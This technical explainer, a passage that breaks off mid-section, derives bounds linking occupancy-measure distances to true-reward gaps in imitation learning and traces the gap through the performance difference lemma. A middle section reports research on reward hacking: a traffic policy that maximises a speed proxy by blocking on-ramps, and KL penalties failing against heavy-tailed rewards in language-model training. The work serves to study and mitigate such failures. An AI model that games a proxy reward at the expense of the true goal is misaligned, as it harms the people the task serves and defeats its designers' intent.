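# Why matching an expert's occupancy measure does not guarantee a small true-reward gap in imitation learning

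## Expert, imitator, occupancy measure and action value

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person driving a car or another program. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, give the examples of robots that learn to handle objects from demonstrations, and distillation, in which a small language model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Imitation learning is attractive because nobody has to write down what counts as doing well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver weighs following distance against speed, stays clear of pedestrians and the curb, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but did not feel able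 to put numbers on these preferences.

When nobody has written down the reward, developers can't use it to score the imitator, so they often compare behaviour instead, checking whether the imitator gets into the same situations as the expert, and does the same things there, about as often. The occupancy measure makes this comparison exact. Under a simple condition, two policies with identical occupancy measures earn the same expected reward, but policies whose occupancy measures are only close can earn very different amounts.

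### States, actions, reward and action value

A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what happens next. An *action* is what the agent does in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *expert* is the policy that produced the demonstrations, and the *imitator* is the policy trained to copy it.

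In this example, a toy car is always at the centre of the road, at the edge, or in the ditch. At each step, its driver either holds the wheel straight or steers towards the centre. If the car is at the centre, both actions keep it there. If it is at the edge, steering returns it to the centre on the next step, while holding straight puts it in the ditch, where it stays whatever the driver does. An *episode* is one run of T steps. Here T is 10, and an episode starts at the centre with probability 0.9 and at the edge with probability 0.1.

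The *true reward* is what we want the policy to earn, and the imitator does not observe it in training. Suppose it is 1 for each step at the centre, 0.5 at the edge and 0 in the ditch. The *return* is the total true reward over an episode, and J is its expected value. The expert holds straight at the centre and steers at the edge, so its return is 10 in most episodes and 9.5 in the rest, and its J is 9.95. The *true-reward gap* is the expert's J minus the imitator's.

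An *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following a stated policy. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) uses the same quantity with costs in place of rewards. If the toy car is at the edge on the first step and the expert drives from the second step on, steering is worth 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 and holding straight is worth 0.5. On the last step of an episode both are worth 0.5, so holding straight no longer loses the 9 points it would lose on the first step. Action values also depend, in general, on the policy that follows. A mistake may lose little reward if a competent driver takes over at once, and much more if the driver who made it continues.

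### The occupancy measure and the return

The *occupancy measure* d(s,a) is the share of time steps that a policy spends in state s taking action a, averaged over episodes:

d(s,a) = (1/T) Σₜ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

For the toy expert, d(edge, steer) is 0.01, because one episode in ten contains one such step out of ten. d(centre, straight) is 0.99, and every other pair has zero.

The link to reward takes two lines. Write the expected return as a sum over steps, then change the order of summation:

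J = Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a)

J = Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) Σₜ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = T Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a).

For the toy expert this gives 10 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 9.95, as before. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) uses the same convention, with costs and a time-averaged distribution over states. Now subtract the imitator's return from the expert's:

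J(expert) − J(imitator) = T Σₛ,ₐ [dᴱ(s,a) − dᴵ(s,a)] r(s,a).

If the two occupancy measures agree on every pair, every bracket is zero and so is the gap. It makes no difference what r is, which is why the result appeals to people who do not know r. The condition is that r depends on nothing except the state and action in the record. (A reward that also depends on the step number needs one occupancy measure per step, or a clock inside the state.)

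The identity gives only the expected return, not the rest of the return distribution. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticize standard methods on these grounds, because they ignore risk. Suppose one policy alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, while another flips a coin at the start and spends the whole episode in one of them. The two policies have the same occupancy measure and expected return, but the first policy's return is always T/2, while the second's is either T or 0.

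An occupancy match is sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary. A toy driver that always steers towards the centre, even when already there, earns the same return as the expert, yet 99 per cent of its steps fall on a state-action pair that the expert never visits. Viano and colleagues use this fact in a method that tries to recover only enough information to match the expert's return, ignoring choices between actions of equal value.

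Much of the literature works with endless episodes in which a discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. The identity still holds with 1/(1−γ) in place of T, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. Some researchers leave the measure unnormalised, so its entries are expected discounted visits and do not sum to one. It therefore helps to check which version a reported distance uses. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, cautions that when activities differ in length, an occupancy measure over decisions counts visits and must be weighted by duration to give time spent.

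### How imitation became occupancy matching

Abbeel and Ng started from features of the state rather than from occupancy. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, with weights that the learner does not know. A policy's *feature expectations* are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The policy's expected return is the weighted sum of these totals, so a policy with the expert's feature expectations earns the expert's expected return, whatever the weights are.

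To find such a policy, their algorithm picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. The final weights may differ from the expert's, because the guarantee depends only on matching the features. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* treats the problem as a game between a player who picks the policy and an opponent who picks the weights least favourable to it.

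Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solved for the occupancy measure directly. Return is linear in occupancy, as the identity above shows, and so are the constraints that define a valid occupancy measure. No entry may be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted visits that arrive from earlier steps. Finding a good policy then becomes a linear program, which fast general-purpose solvers can handle.

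Syed and colleagues also proved that every table obeying these rules is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that dividing recovers the policy:

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σₐ′ d(s,a′).

The theorem concerns discounted problems and policies that apply the same rule at every step. (With a fixed T, the division works step by step.) For the toy expert at the edge, the division gives steering a probability of 0.01/0.01 = 1. In the ditch it gives 0/0, which leaves the choice of action undefined. This doesn't matter for an imitator that matches the occupancy measure exactly, because it never reaches the ditch. But an imitator with a near match may well get there, and the expert's occupancy measure doesn't determine what it should do.

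The same paper connects feature matching to occupancy matching. Suppose the list of features has one entry for each state-action pair, which is 1 when the agent is in that pair and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, so occupancy matching is feature matching without a commitment to any particular features. Syed and colleagues describe this choice of features as the case where the learner knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others.

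*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) derives occupancy matching from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function under which the expert does better than other policies. Practitioners usually then train a policy on the inferred reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper shows that the two stages together produce the policy that minimises a penalty on the difference between its occupancy measure and the expert's, minus a bonus for randomness in its actions. The form of the penalty depends on how the first stage restrains its choice of reward. With no restraint, the policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

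The proof treats the inferred costs (Ho and Ermon work with costs, the negative of rewards) as Lagrange multipliers. The underlying problem is to find the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's at every state-action pair. Each equality is a constraint with its own multiplier. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the multipliers, and reinforcement learning with those multipliers as costs finds the policy. Together, the two steps therefore match the expert's occupancy measure.

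Ho and Ermon argued against matching the data exactly. Demonstrations are finite, so in a large environment most of the expert's recorded occupancy values are exactly zero, and an exact match would forbid the imitator from visiting any state-action pair absent from the demonstrations. They relaxed the constraint to a smooth penalty, so practical occupancy matching is approximate by design, even when training goes well.

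### Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning of the expert's actions on the states in the demonstrations. The learner adjusts its policy to maximise the probability of the recorded actions in the recorded states, and it need not run the policy while it learns. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a small neural network on simulated road images to turn camera and range-finder input into a steering direction. Later, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a person's driving instead, and about five minutes at 4 miles per hour was enough. He recognised that a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the network never sees how to recover after straying. To supply those examples, he shifted each image sideways in software, in seven steps of 25 centimetres in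 each direction, and corrected the steering to match. The same problem arises with the toy car, where an imitator that always holds straight agrees with the expert on 99 per cent of the expert's steps but goes into the ditch in every episode that starts at the edge.

Adversarial imitation works on the occupancy measure directly, which requires running the imitator. In Ho and Ermon's version, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the imitator's state-action pairs from the expert's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and taking a reinforcement-learning step that moves the imitator towards pairs the discriminator attributes to the expert. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives the ideal discriminator's output as dᴵ/(dᴵ + dᴱ), the probability that a pair came from the imitator. The toy imitator that always holds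 straight spends 0.90 of its steps at the centre, 0.01 going straight at the edge and 0.09 in the ditch. The ideal output is 1 in the ditch, about 0.48 at the centre and 0 for steering at the edge, so the training signal pushes the imitator towards steering at the edge, the one action it lacks, provided that it occasionally tries that action. When the ideal output is one half on every pair that either policy visits, the occupancy measures are equal.

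Ho and Ermon compared behavioural cloning with adversarial imitation on nine simulated control tasks. They could measure the outcome because they had the true cost for each task. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of expert performance, while the adversarial method equalled the expert at every dataset size they tried. On the Reacher task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. Adversarial training also used far more interaction with the environment, roughly as much as training the experts from the true cost had taken.

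### Falling short of an exact match

The zero-gap result requires the true occupancy measures to be equal on every state-action pair that can affect the reward. In practice, this condition fails in several ways, and the toy car example can illustrate each one.

The occupancy measures may match only approximately. For the imitator that always holds straight, a tenth of the probability would have to move to turn its occupancy measure into the expert's, and its expected return is 9.05 against the expert's 9.95, a gap of only 0.9. If each step in the ditch lost 100 points instead of earning nothing, both occupancy measures would stay the same and the expert would still earn 9.95, but the imitator's expected return would fall to about −81. Any bound on the gap must therefore depend on the size of the rewards as well as the distance between the occupancy measures.

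The expert's occupancy measure is also an estimate, often from few demonstrations. If ten episodes of the toy expert are recorded, there is about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none starts at the edge. All hundred recorded steps are then at the centre, and what the imitator does at the edge depends on incidental details of its training.

Whether two occupancy measures appear to match also depends on the test used. A test that measured only how often each car is at the edge would find 0.01 for both drivers, although one steers to safety and the other does not. A trained discriminator is a much better test, but Xu and colleagues point out that a network of limited capacity measures something other than the ideal divergence, and it can miss differences that a richer one would detect.

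Finally, the record may omit something the reward depends on. Suppose the true reward penalises speed, but the log records only position and steering. A slow expert and a fast imitator can then have identical occupancy measures over the logged variables, and more demonstrations in the same format will not distinguish them. Some methods learn from video or other records without actions, and *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of that work, warns that matching how often the expert visits each state does not in general ensure similar behaviour. Abbeel and Ng considered a milder case in which the features capture most of the reward and leave a remainder. Their guarantee then weakens in proportion to the largest value the remainder takes in any state, so it is useful if the omitted part is small everywhere but much less so if it is large in a state like the ditch.

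## Converting an occupancy distance into a bound on the reward gap

The easiest way to bound the true-reward gap using an occupancy distance is to multiply the total variation between the two occupancy measures by the episode length and by the difference between the largest and smallest reward. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two measures.

### The total variation bound

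The derivation starts from the identity for the gap:

J(expert) − J(imitator) = T Σₛ,ₐ [dᴱ(s,a) − dᴵ(s,a)] r(s,a).

Each occupancy measure sums to one, so the brackets sum to zero. The positive brackets add up to the total variation, written TV, and the negative ones to −TV. Where the expert visits more often, reward is at most r_max, so those pairs contribute at most TV × r_max. Where the imitator visits more often, reward is at least r_min, so those pairs contribute at most −TV × r_min. Adding the two contributions and multiplying by T gives

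J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ T × (r_max − r_min) × TV.

The bound equals the true gap when all the displaced probability moves from a pair with the largest reward to a pair with the smallest. The toy car that always holds straight comes close, with a bound of 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1 and a true gap of 0.9. Nine tenths of its displaced probability moves from the centre to the ditch. The remaining tenth moves between two actions at the edge that both earn 0.5, so it adds nothing to the gap. If the reward for each step in the ditch is −100, the bound rises to 101 and the gap to 90.9.

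Xu and colleagues write the same bound as 2 × R_max × T × TV, for rewards between −R_max and R_max. Adding a constant to every reward changes both returns equally, so it does not change the gap. One can therefore centre the rewards on zero before applying this form, which makes R_max as small as possible.

Total variation can exaggerate the difference between policies when states are continuous. Two robot arms that always differ by a millimetre never share an exact state, so their total variation can be 1 even if they earn nearly the same reward. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) uses total variation for environments with random transitions but the Wasserstein distance for deterministic ones. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability has to move as well as how much of it moves. If reward changes by at most L per unit of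 distance, the gap is at most T × L × the Wasserstein distance. This bound doesn't help when reward drops suddenly, as with a collision penalty, because there is no useful L.

### The Jensen–Shannon version

Adversarial imitation with an ideal discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a developer may have an estimate of that instead of total variation. Its definition builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

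KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q),

which is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P puts probability where Q has little. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is the average of KL(dᴱ‖m) and KL(dᴵ‖m), where m is the midpoint (dᴱ + dᴵ)/2.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, converted it into a reward bound with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that KL is at least 2 × TV². Each occupancy measure is half as far from the midpoint as from the other measure, so each of the two KL terms is at least 2 × (TV/2)², or TV²/2. Their average is then at least TV²/2 as well, which means that TV ≤ √(2 × JS). Substituting this into the total variation bound gives

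J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ 2√2 × R_max × T × √JS.

The same argument bounds the reward gap by √2 × R_max × T × √KL, where KL is the KL divergence between the occupancy measures in either direction. The square root matters in practice because a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0001 still allows a total variation of 0.014.

### The chi-squared version

The chi-squared divergence divides each squared difference by the expert's occupancy:

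χ² = Σₛ,ₐ [dᴵ(s,a) − dᴱ(s,a)]² / dᴱ(s,a).

It leads to a bound that uses the standard deviation of reward under the expert, written σ, in place of the full reward range. Let r̄ be the expert's average reward per step. Subtracting r̄ from every reward leaves the gap unchanged, because the brackets sum to zero:

gap / T = Σₛ,ₐ [dᴱ(s,a) − dᴵ(s,a)] [r(s,a) − r̄].

Now multiply and divide each term by √dᴱ:

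gap / T = Σₛ,ₐ { √dᴱ(s,a) [r(s,a) − r̄] } × { [dᴱ(s,a) − dᴵ(s,a)] / √dᴱ(s,a) }.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of the left-hand factors sum to Σ dᴱ (r − r̄)², which is σ². The squares of the right-hand factors sum to χ². Therefore

J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ T × σ × √χ².

Xu and colleagues give a chi-squared bound with R_max in place of σ. Since σ can't exceed R_max, the bound with σ is never looser, and it is much tighter when the expert's reward is nearly constant. The σ bound holds with equality when reward decreases linearly with dᴵ/dᴱ, which means the imitator overuses each pair in proportion to how far its reward falls below the expert's average.

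The proof requires dᴱ to be positive wherever dᴵ is. If the imitator does anything that the expert never does, one term of χ² has a zero denominator, so χ² is infinite. No finite bound based on σ could hold in that case, because σ depends only on rewards the expert receives. The toy expert never enters the ditch, so its σ is about 0.05 whether the ditch earns 0 or loses 100. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reach the same conclusion by calculating the worst reward function that fits what is known about a reference policy. Their constraints have no effect where the reference policy never goes, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low.

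The total variation bound does cover such pairs, but only for someone who knows r_min, including for pairs that no demonstration contains.

### A rare action that costs 999

Suppose an episode has T = 100 steps and a single state. The ordinary action earns 1 and a rare action earns −999. The expert takes the rare action with probability 0.0001 per step, and the imitator with probability 0.001. Their expected returns are

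expert: 100 × (0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 999) = 90

imitator: 100 × (0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999) = 0.

The total variation distance between the two policies' occupancy measures is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, so they overlap on 99.91 per cent of their probability, but the imitator still loses the expert's whole return. For the bounds that use R_max, we first add 499 to every reward so that rewards run from −500 to 500.

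| Distance | Value | Bound on the gap (true gap 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0009 | 100 × 1,000 × 0.0009 = 90 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.000214 | 2√2 × 500 × 100 × √0.000214 ≈ 2,070 |
| KL(dᴵ‖dᴱ) | 0.00140 | √2 × 500 × 100 × √0.00140 ≈ 2,650 |
| Chi-squared, with σ | 0.0081 | 100 × 10 × √0.0081 ≈ 90 |
| Chi-squared, with R_max | 0.0081 | 500 × 100 × √0.0081 ≈ 4,500 |

The total variation bound is exact because all the displaced probability moves from the best action to the worst. The chi-squared bound with σ is also exact, as it always is with only two pairs. The Jensen–Shannon bound is about 23 times too large, or 46 times without the shift, using R_max = 999. Pinsker's inequality is very loose for rare events. Here it gives only the lower bound JS ≥ TV²/2, or 0.0000004, and the actual JS is more than 500 times that.

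So whether a distance of 0.0009 is small depends on the reward range. Someone who assumed rewards lie between 0 and 1 would calculate a largest possible gap of 0.09, which is a thousand times too small. The demonstrations might not show that this assumption is wrong. Ten recorded episodes contain 1,000 steps, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the expert never takes the rare action in them. In that case, σ estimated from those episodes would be zero instead of 10, even if the record included rewards.

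### Small KL divergence with unlimited rewards

Every bound that uses the reward range grows as the worst reward gets lower, and becomes infinite if there is no lowest reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the gap can then be large however small the KL divergence is, if the distribution is heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any such distribution Q, there is a distribution P whose KL divergence from Q is as small as one likes and whose mean is as large as one likes.

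The proof constructs P by choosing a high threshold t and scaling up the part of Q above t until its total probability is c/t, for some constant c. Every value in that part exceeds t, so it contributes more than c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/Q(X > t)). In a heavy-tailed distribution this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the contribution to the mean stays above c.

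Kwa and colleagues studied rewards that are too high, but their theorem applies equally to losses. Suppose an expert's loss per step exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which makes its average loss 1.5. With c = 100 and t = one million, the imitator's loss exceeds t with probability c/t = 0.0001. Its average loss is about 150 higher than the expert's, and the KL divergence is about 0.003. With t = one billion, the average loss is still about 150 higher, but the divergence falls to about 0.0000045.

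The chi-squared divergence increases instead, from about 10¹⁰ at the lower threshold to about 10¹³ at the higher one. The expert's losses have a finite standard deviation of about 0.87, so the chi-squared bound still holds, but at these values it is far too large to be useful. KL fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of dᴵ/dᴱ, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself.

Kwa and colleagues show that if the distribution is light-tailed, the means converge as the KL divergence goes to zero, even if the values are unbounded above. They also prove a version of the heavy-tail theorem for policies in environments, such as text generation, where each action has a fixed result and the return depends only on the final state. They add that the weakness remains when the KL penalty applies to occupancy measures.

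How often this happens depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's outputs, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These tests covered only those two models, and a developer's own true reward may behave differently. Financial returns, for example, are known to be heavy-tailed. Limiting the reward to a fixed range restores a finite bound, but the bound then applies to the limited reward. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a trading agent with limited rewards has no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

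### Chi-squared penalties in reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides the most direct experimental comparison of these distances, although it studies policies trained on a proxy reward, not imitation. A designer who can't write down the true reward trains a policy on an approximation instead. Reward hacking occurs when the trained policy earns less true reward than the *base policy* that the designer started from. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed. A policy trained on it makes cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

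Laidlaw and colleagues assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the pairs that the base policy visits. They measure each reward's gain over the base policy per step, in standard deviations under the base policy, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²],

where χ² compares the trained policy's occupancy measure with the base policy's. The proof is the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above, applied to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. It also needs the trained policy to avoid every pair that the base policy never visits. The result suggests a training method: maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². An imitator has no proxy gain to set against the penalty, so for imitation the argument limits the loss and promises no improvement.

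Developers more often penalise differences between action distributions, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits, as is standard when training language models on human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty based on an f-divergence, such as KL or chi-squared, or on any increasing function of one, can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general. For each such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

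The counterexample depends on how long a policy stays in one state. In a good state, the base policy takes an action with probability 1 − γ per step that moves it permanently to a bad state. The other policy takes that action twice as often. With γ = 0.99, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, so the action distributions differ by only 0.01, but the share of time spent in the good state falls by a third. The proxy reward ranks the bad state above the good one, so this change increases it. The proxy still correlates positively with the true reward because the two agree on two other states. As γ approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities shrinks to zero, but the loss of time in the good state does not. A penalty on occupancy differences captures that loss directly. The same problem affects an imitator judged by how well its action probabilities match the expert's.

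Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic lockdown policy, insulin dosing and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
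| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action distribution, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action distribution, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

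Penalties on action distributions and penalties on occupancy measures differed most clearly in insulin dosing. The action penalties left the policy slightly worse than the base policy, while both occupancy penalties removed most of the gap to training on the true reward. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step and end up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. In traffic the differences were small, and a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored only −2.18. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model, where the two kinds of penalty coincide because each episode is a single response to a prompt. The base model scored 16.37, and the trained model scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty.

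These results favour comparing occupancies over comparing action probabilities and, more weakly, favour chi-squared over KL. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the original method sets its penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer would not have in practice. They also found that the method's policies still visited some pairs the base policy never visits, because the network estimating the divergence had too little training. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) object in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that staying close to a trusted policy often blocks legitimate improvement. This objection matters less for an imitator, which aims to match the expert's performance.

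### When the bound is useful

The rare-action example has a reward range of 1,000, but many tasks have a much smaller range. Suppose a task pays between 0 and 1 per step for 100 steps, and the total variation is 0.01. The gap is then at most 1 point out of a possible 100, regardless of which state-action pairs gain or lose probability. This bound holds for every reward function within the range, so applying it doesn't require knowing which actions are good.

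The bound also grows only linearly with T. Bounds for behavioural cloning, which are based on how far the imitator's action probabilities differ from the expert's, grow with T² in the worst case. Xu and colleagues show with an example that this growth is unavoidable. The example has a single decision, at the start of an endless episode. One action leads permanently to a state earning 1 per step, and the other to a state earning −1. The expert chooses the good action with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99, equivalent to about 100 steps, the expert earns 79.2 and the imitator 69.3, a gap of 9.9.

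Only 1 per cent of the discounted time falls on the decision itself, so the average disagreement in action probabilities is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The total variation between occupancy measures is 0.05, a hundred times larger, because it also includes the time spent in the wrong state afterwards. The occupancy bound is 100 × 2 × 0.05 = 10, close to the true gap. The cloning bound is also 10, but its calculation, 100² × 2 × 0.0005, needs a second factor of 100 because occupancy distance already includes one factor of T. An occupancy distance of 0.001 is therefore harder to achieve than an action disagreement of 0.001, and Xu and colleagues explicitly say that their result doesn't make adversarial imitation better overall.

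The difference appears in experiments. Xu, Li and Yu (2019) trained imitators on three simulated walking robots, using 25 expert trajectories for each, and varied the discount factor. As a higher discount factor lengthened the effective episode, the gap to the expert widened much faster for behavioural cloning than for the adversarial methods, especially on the one-legged Hopper. The adversarial methods needed about three million steps of interaction with the simulator.

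For someone deciding whether to accept an imitator, the bound is most convenient in reverse. To keep the gap below Δ, it is enough that

TV ≤ Δ / [T × (r_max − r_min)].

For the 100-step task with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 point requires a total variation of at most 0.01. In the rare-action example, the same guarantee requires at most 0.00001, so the imitator could take the rare action with probability at most 0.00011 per step, compared with the expert's 0.0001. This requirement is strict partly because it doesn't account for recoverability, the limit on how much reward one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over.

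## Tracing the gap to the value of each mistaken action

The performance difference lemma gives the true-reward gap exactly, as a sum over individual actions, where each term is the total reward that the action gains or loses. Multiplying an occupancy distance by the range of rewards is less precise because it assumes the worst case, that all the displaced probability moves from the highest reward to the lowest. However, the lemma requires action values, which demonstrations do not contain.

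### The performance difference lemma

Let Qᴱ(s,a) be the action value if the expert chooses all later actions, and Qᴵ(s,a) the action value if the imitator does. The *state values* Vᴱ(s) and Vᴵ(s) are the expected totals when the expert or the imitator, respectively, also chooses the action in s. All four depend on how many steps remain, so in this section the step number counts as part of the state.

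The lemma has two forms. The *expert-state form* averages over the expert's states and actions and uses the imitator's values:

J(expert) − J(imitator) = T Σₛ,ₐ dᴱ(s,a) [Qᴵ(s,a) − Vᴵ(s)].

The *imitator-state form* averages over the imitator's states and actions and uses the expert's values:

J(expert) − J(imitator) = T Σₛ,ₐ dᴵ(s,a) [Vᴱ(s) − Qᴱ(s,a)].

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, call Q(s,a) − V(s) the *advantage* of an action. Viano and colleagues credit the lemma to that paper and to a 1960 work by Howard.

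Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the discounted version by splitting off one step at a time. With a fixed T, it is easier to let the two policies share an episode. Let Jₖ be the expected return when the expert drives the first k steps and the imitator drives the rest. With k = 0 this is the imitator's return, and with k = T it is the expert's, so the gap is the sum of the changes in between:

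J(expert) − J(imitator) = Σₖ (Jₖ − Jₖ₋₁), for k from 1 to T.

Jₖ and Jₖ₋₁ differ only at step k, where the expert acts in Jₖ and the imitator acts in Jₖ₋₁. In both cases the expert acts for the first k − 1 steps, so the state distribution at step k and the expected reward before it are the same. The imitator acts from step k + 1 onwards in both cases. Jₖ − Jₖ₋₁ is therefore the average of Qᴵ(s,a) − Vᴵ(s) over the states that the expert reaches at step k, where a is the expert's action. Summing over all steps weights each state-action pair by the expert's expected number of visits, T × dᴱ(s,a), which gives the expert-state form. The same argument, with the imitator acting first and the expert finishing, gives the imitator-state form.

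We can check this with the toy car that always holds straight. Its only mistake that matters is holding straight at the edge on the first step, and it is at the edge then with probability 0.1. If the expert drives afterwards, steering at that step is worth 9.5 and holding straight is worth 0.5, so the gap is 0.1 × (9.5 − 0.5) = 0.9, as before.

Terms can also be zero or negative. If two actions have the same value, the choice between them adds nothing to the gap, however often the policies differ. If the imitator takes a better action than the expert would have, Qᴱ(s,a) exceeds Vᴱ(s) and the gap shrinks.

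### What demonstrations leave out

The expert-state form needs Qᴵ as well as samples of the expert's states and actions, and demonstrations provide only the samples. Measuring Qᴵ would mean putting the imitator in one of the expert's states, making it take the expert's action, letting it continue to the end of the episode and adding up the true reward. This requires an environment to run the imitator in and a way to compute the true reward.

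The imitator-state form also requires running the imitator, this time to find which states it reaches. It then requires the value, in each of those states, of taking the imitator's action and following the expert from the next step on. Ordinary demonstrations contain no rewards, and Viano and colleagues remark that it is unclear how a learner could estimate the expert's values directly without them.

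Recording the rewards would not be enough either. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, its records show the value of only that action, for which Qᴱ(s,a) equals Vᴱ(s) and the term in the lemma is zero. Every nonzero term involves an action the expert never takes in that state, so the records contain no example of what happens after it.

### One wrong step on a ledge

An example with a single mistake shows how much these missing values matter. An episode has T = 100 steps and starts on a ledge. Each step that ends on the ledge earns a reward of 1, and any other step earns 0. The expert never leaves the ledge. The imitator acts like the expert except on the first step, when it steps off with probability 0.05.

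If the fall is permanent, the imitator loses all 100 points, so the gap is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the imitator can climb back on the next step and does so, it loses only 1 point and the gap is 0.05. Its action error, averaged over the expert's states, is 0.0005 in both cases, because it errs with probability 0.05 on one step in a hundred. A developer who tested the imitator's predictions on held-out demonstrations would therefore get the same score in both cases.

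A third possibility is that the imitator could recover from the fall in a single step but stays at the bottom because no demonstration showed it what to do there.

| | Permanent fall | Repairable, imitator climbs back | Repairable, imitator stays down |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-reward gap | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Action error on the expert's states | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Action error on the imitator's states | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
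| Total variation between occupancy measures | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Most that one wrong action loses if the expert takes over | 100 | 1 | 1 |

When the imitator stays down, both forms of the lemma give a loss of 5, but they divide it differently. In the expert-state form, the whole loss belongs to the first step, because stepping off and then following the imitator loses 100 points. In the imitator-state form, each mistake loses only 1 point, because the expert would climb straight back, but the imitator makes 100 mistakes by stepping off and then failing to climb on each of the 99 remaining steps.

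Occupancy distance separates the harmless slip from the other two cases because it counts the time spent at the bottom. But if the wrong step led to a second ledge that also gave a reward of 1 per step, the total variation would still be 0.05, while the true gap would be zero.

This problem is called *compounding error*. A small error rate on the expert's states becomes a much larger loss when the imitator runs by itself. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) traced it to the fact that a policy's actions influence the states it later faces, whereas standard supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Their bound on the loss grows with T², and on the ledge it is 0.0005 × 100² = 5.

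### Recoverability and three kinds of matching

The last row of the table is the *recoverability constant*, H. Replacing every value difference in the imitator-state form with H gives a bound:

gap ≤ H × T × (the imitator's action error on its own states).

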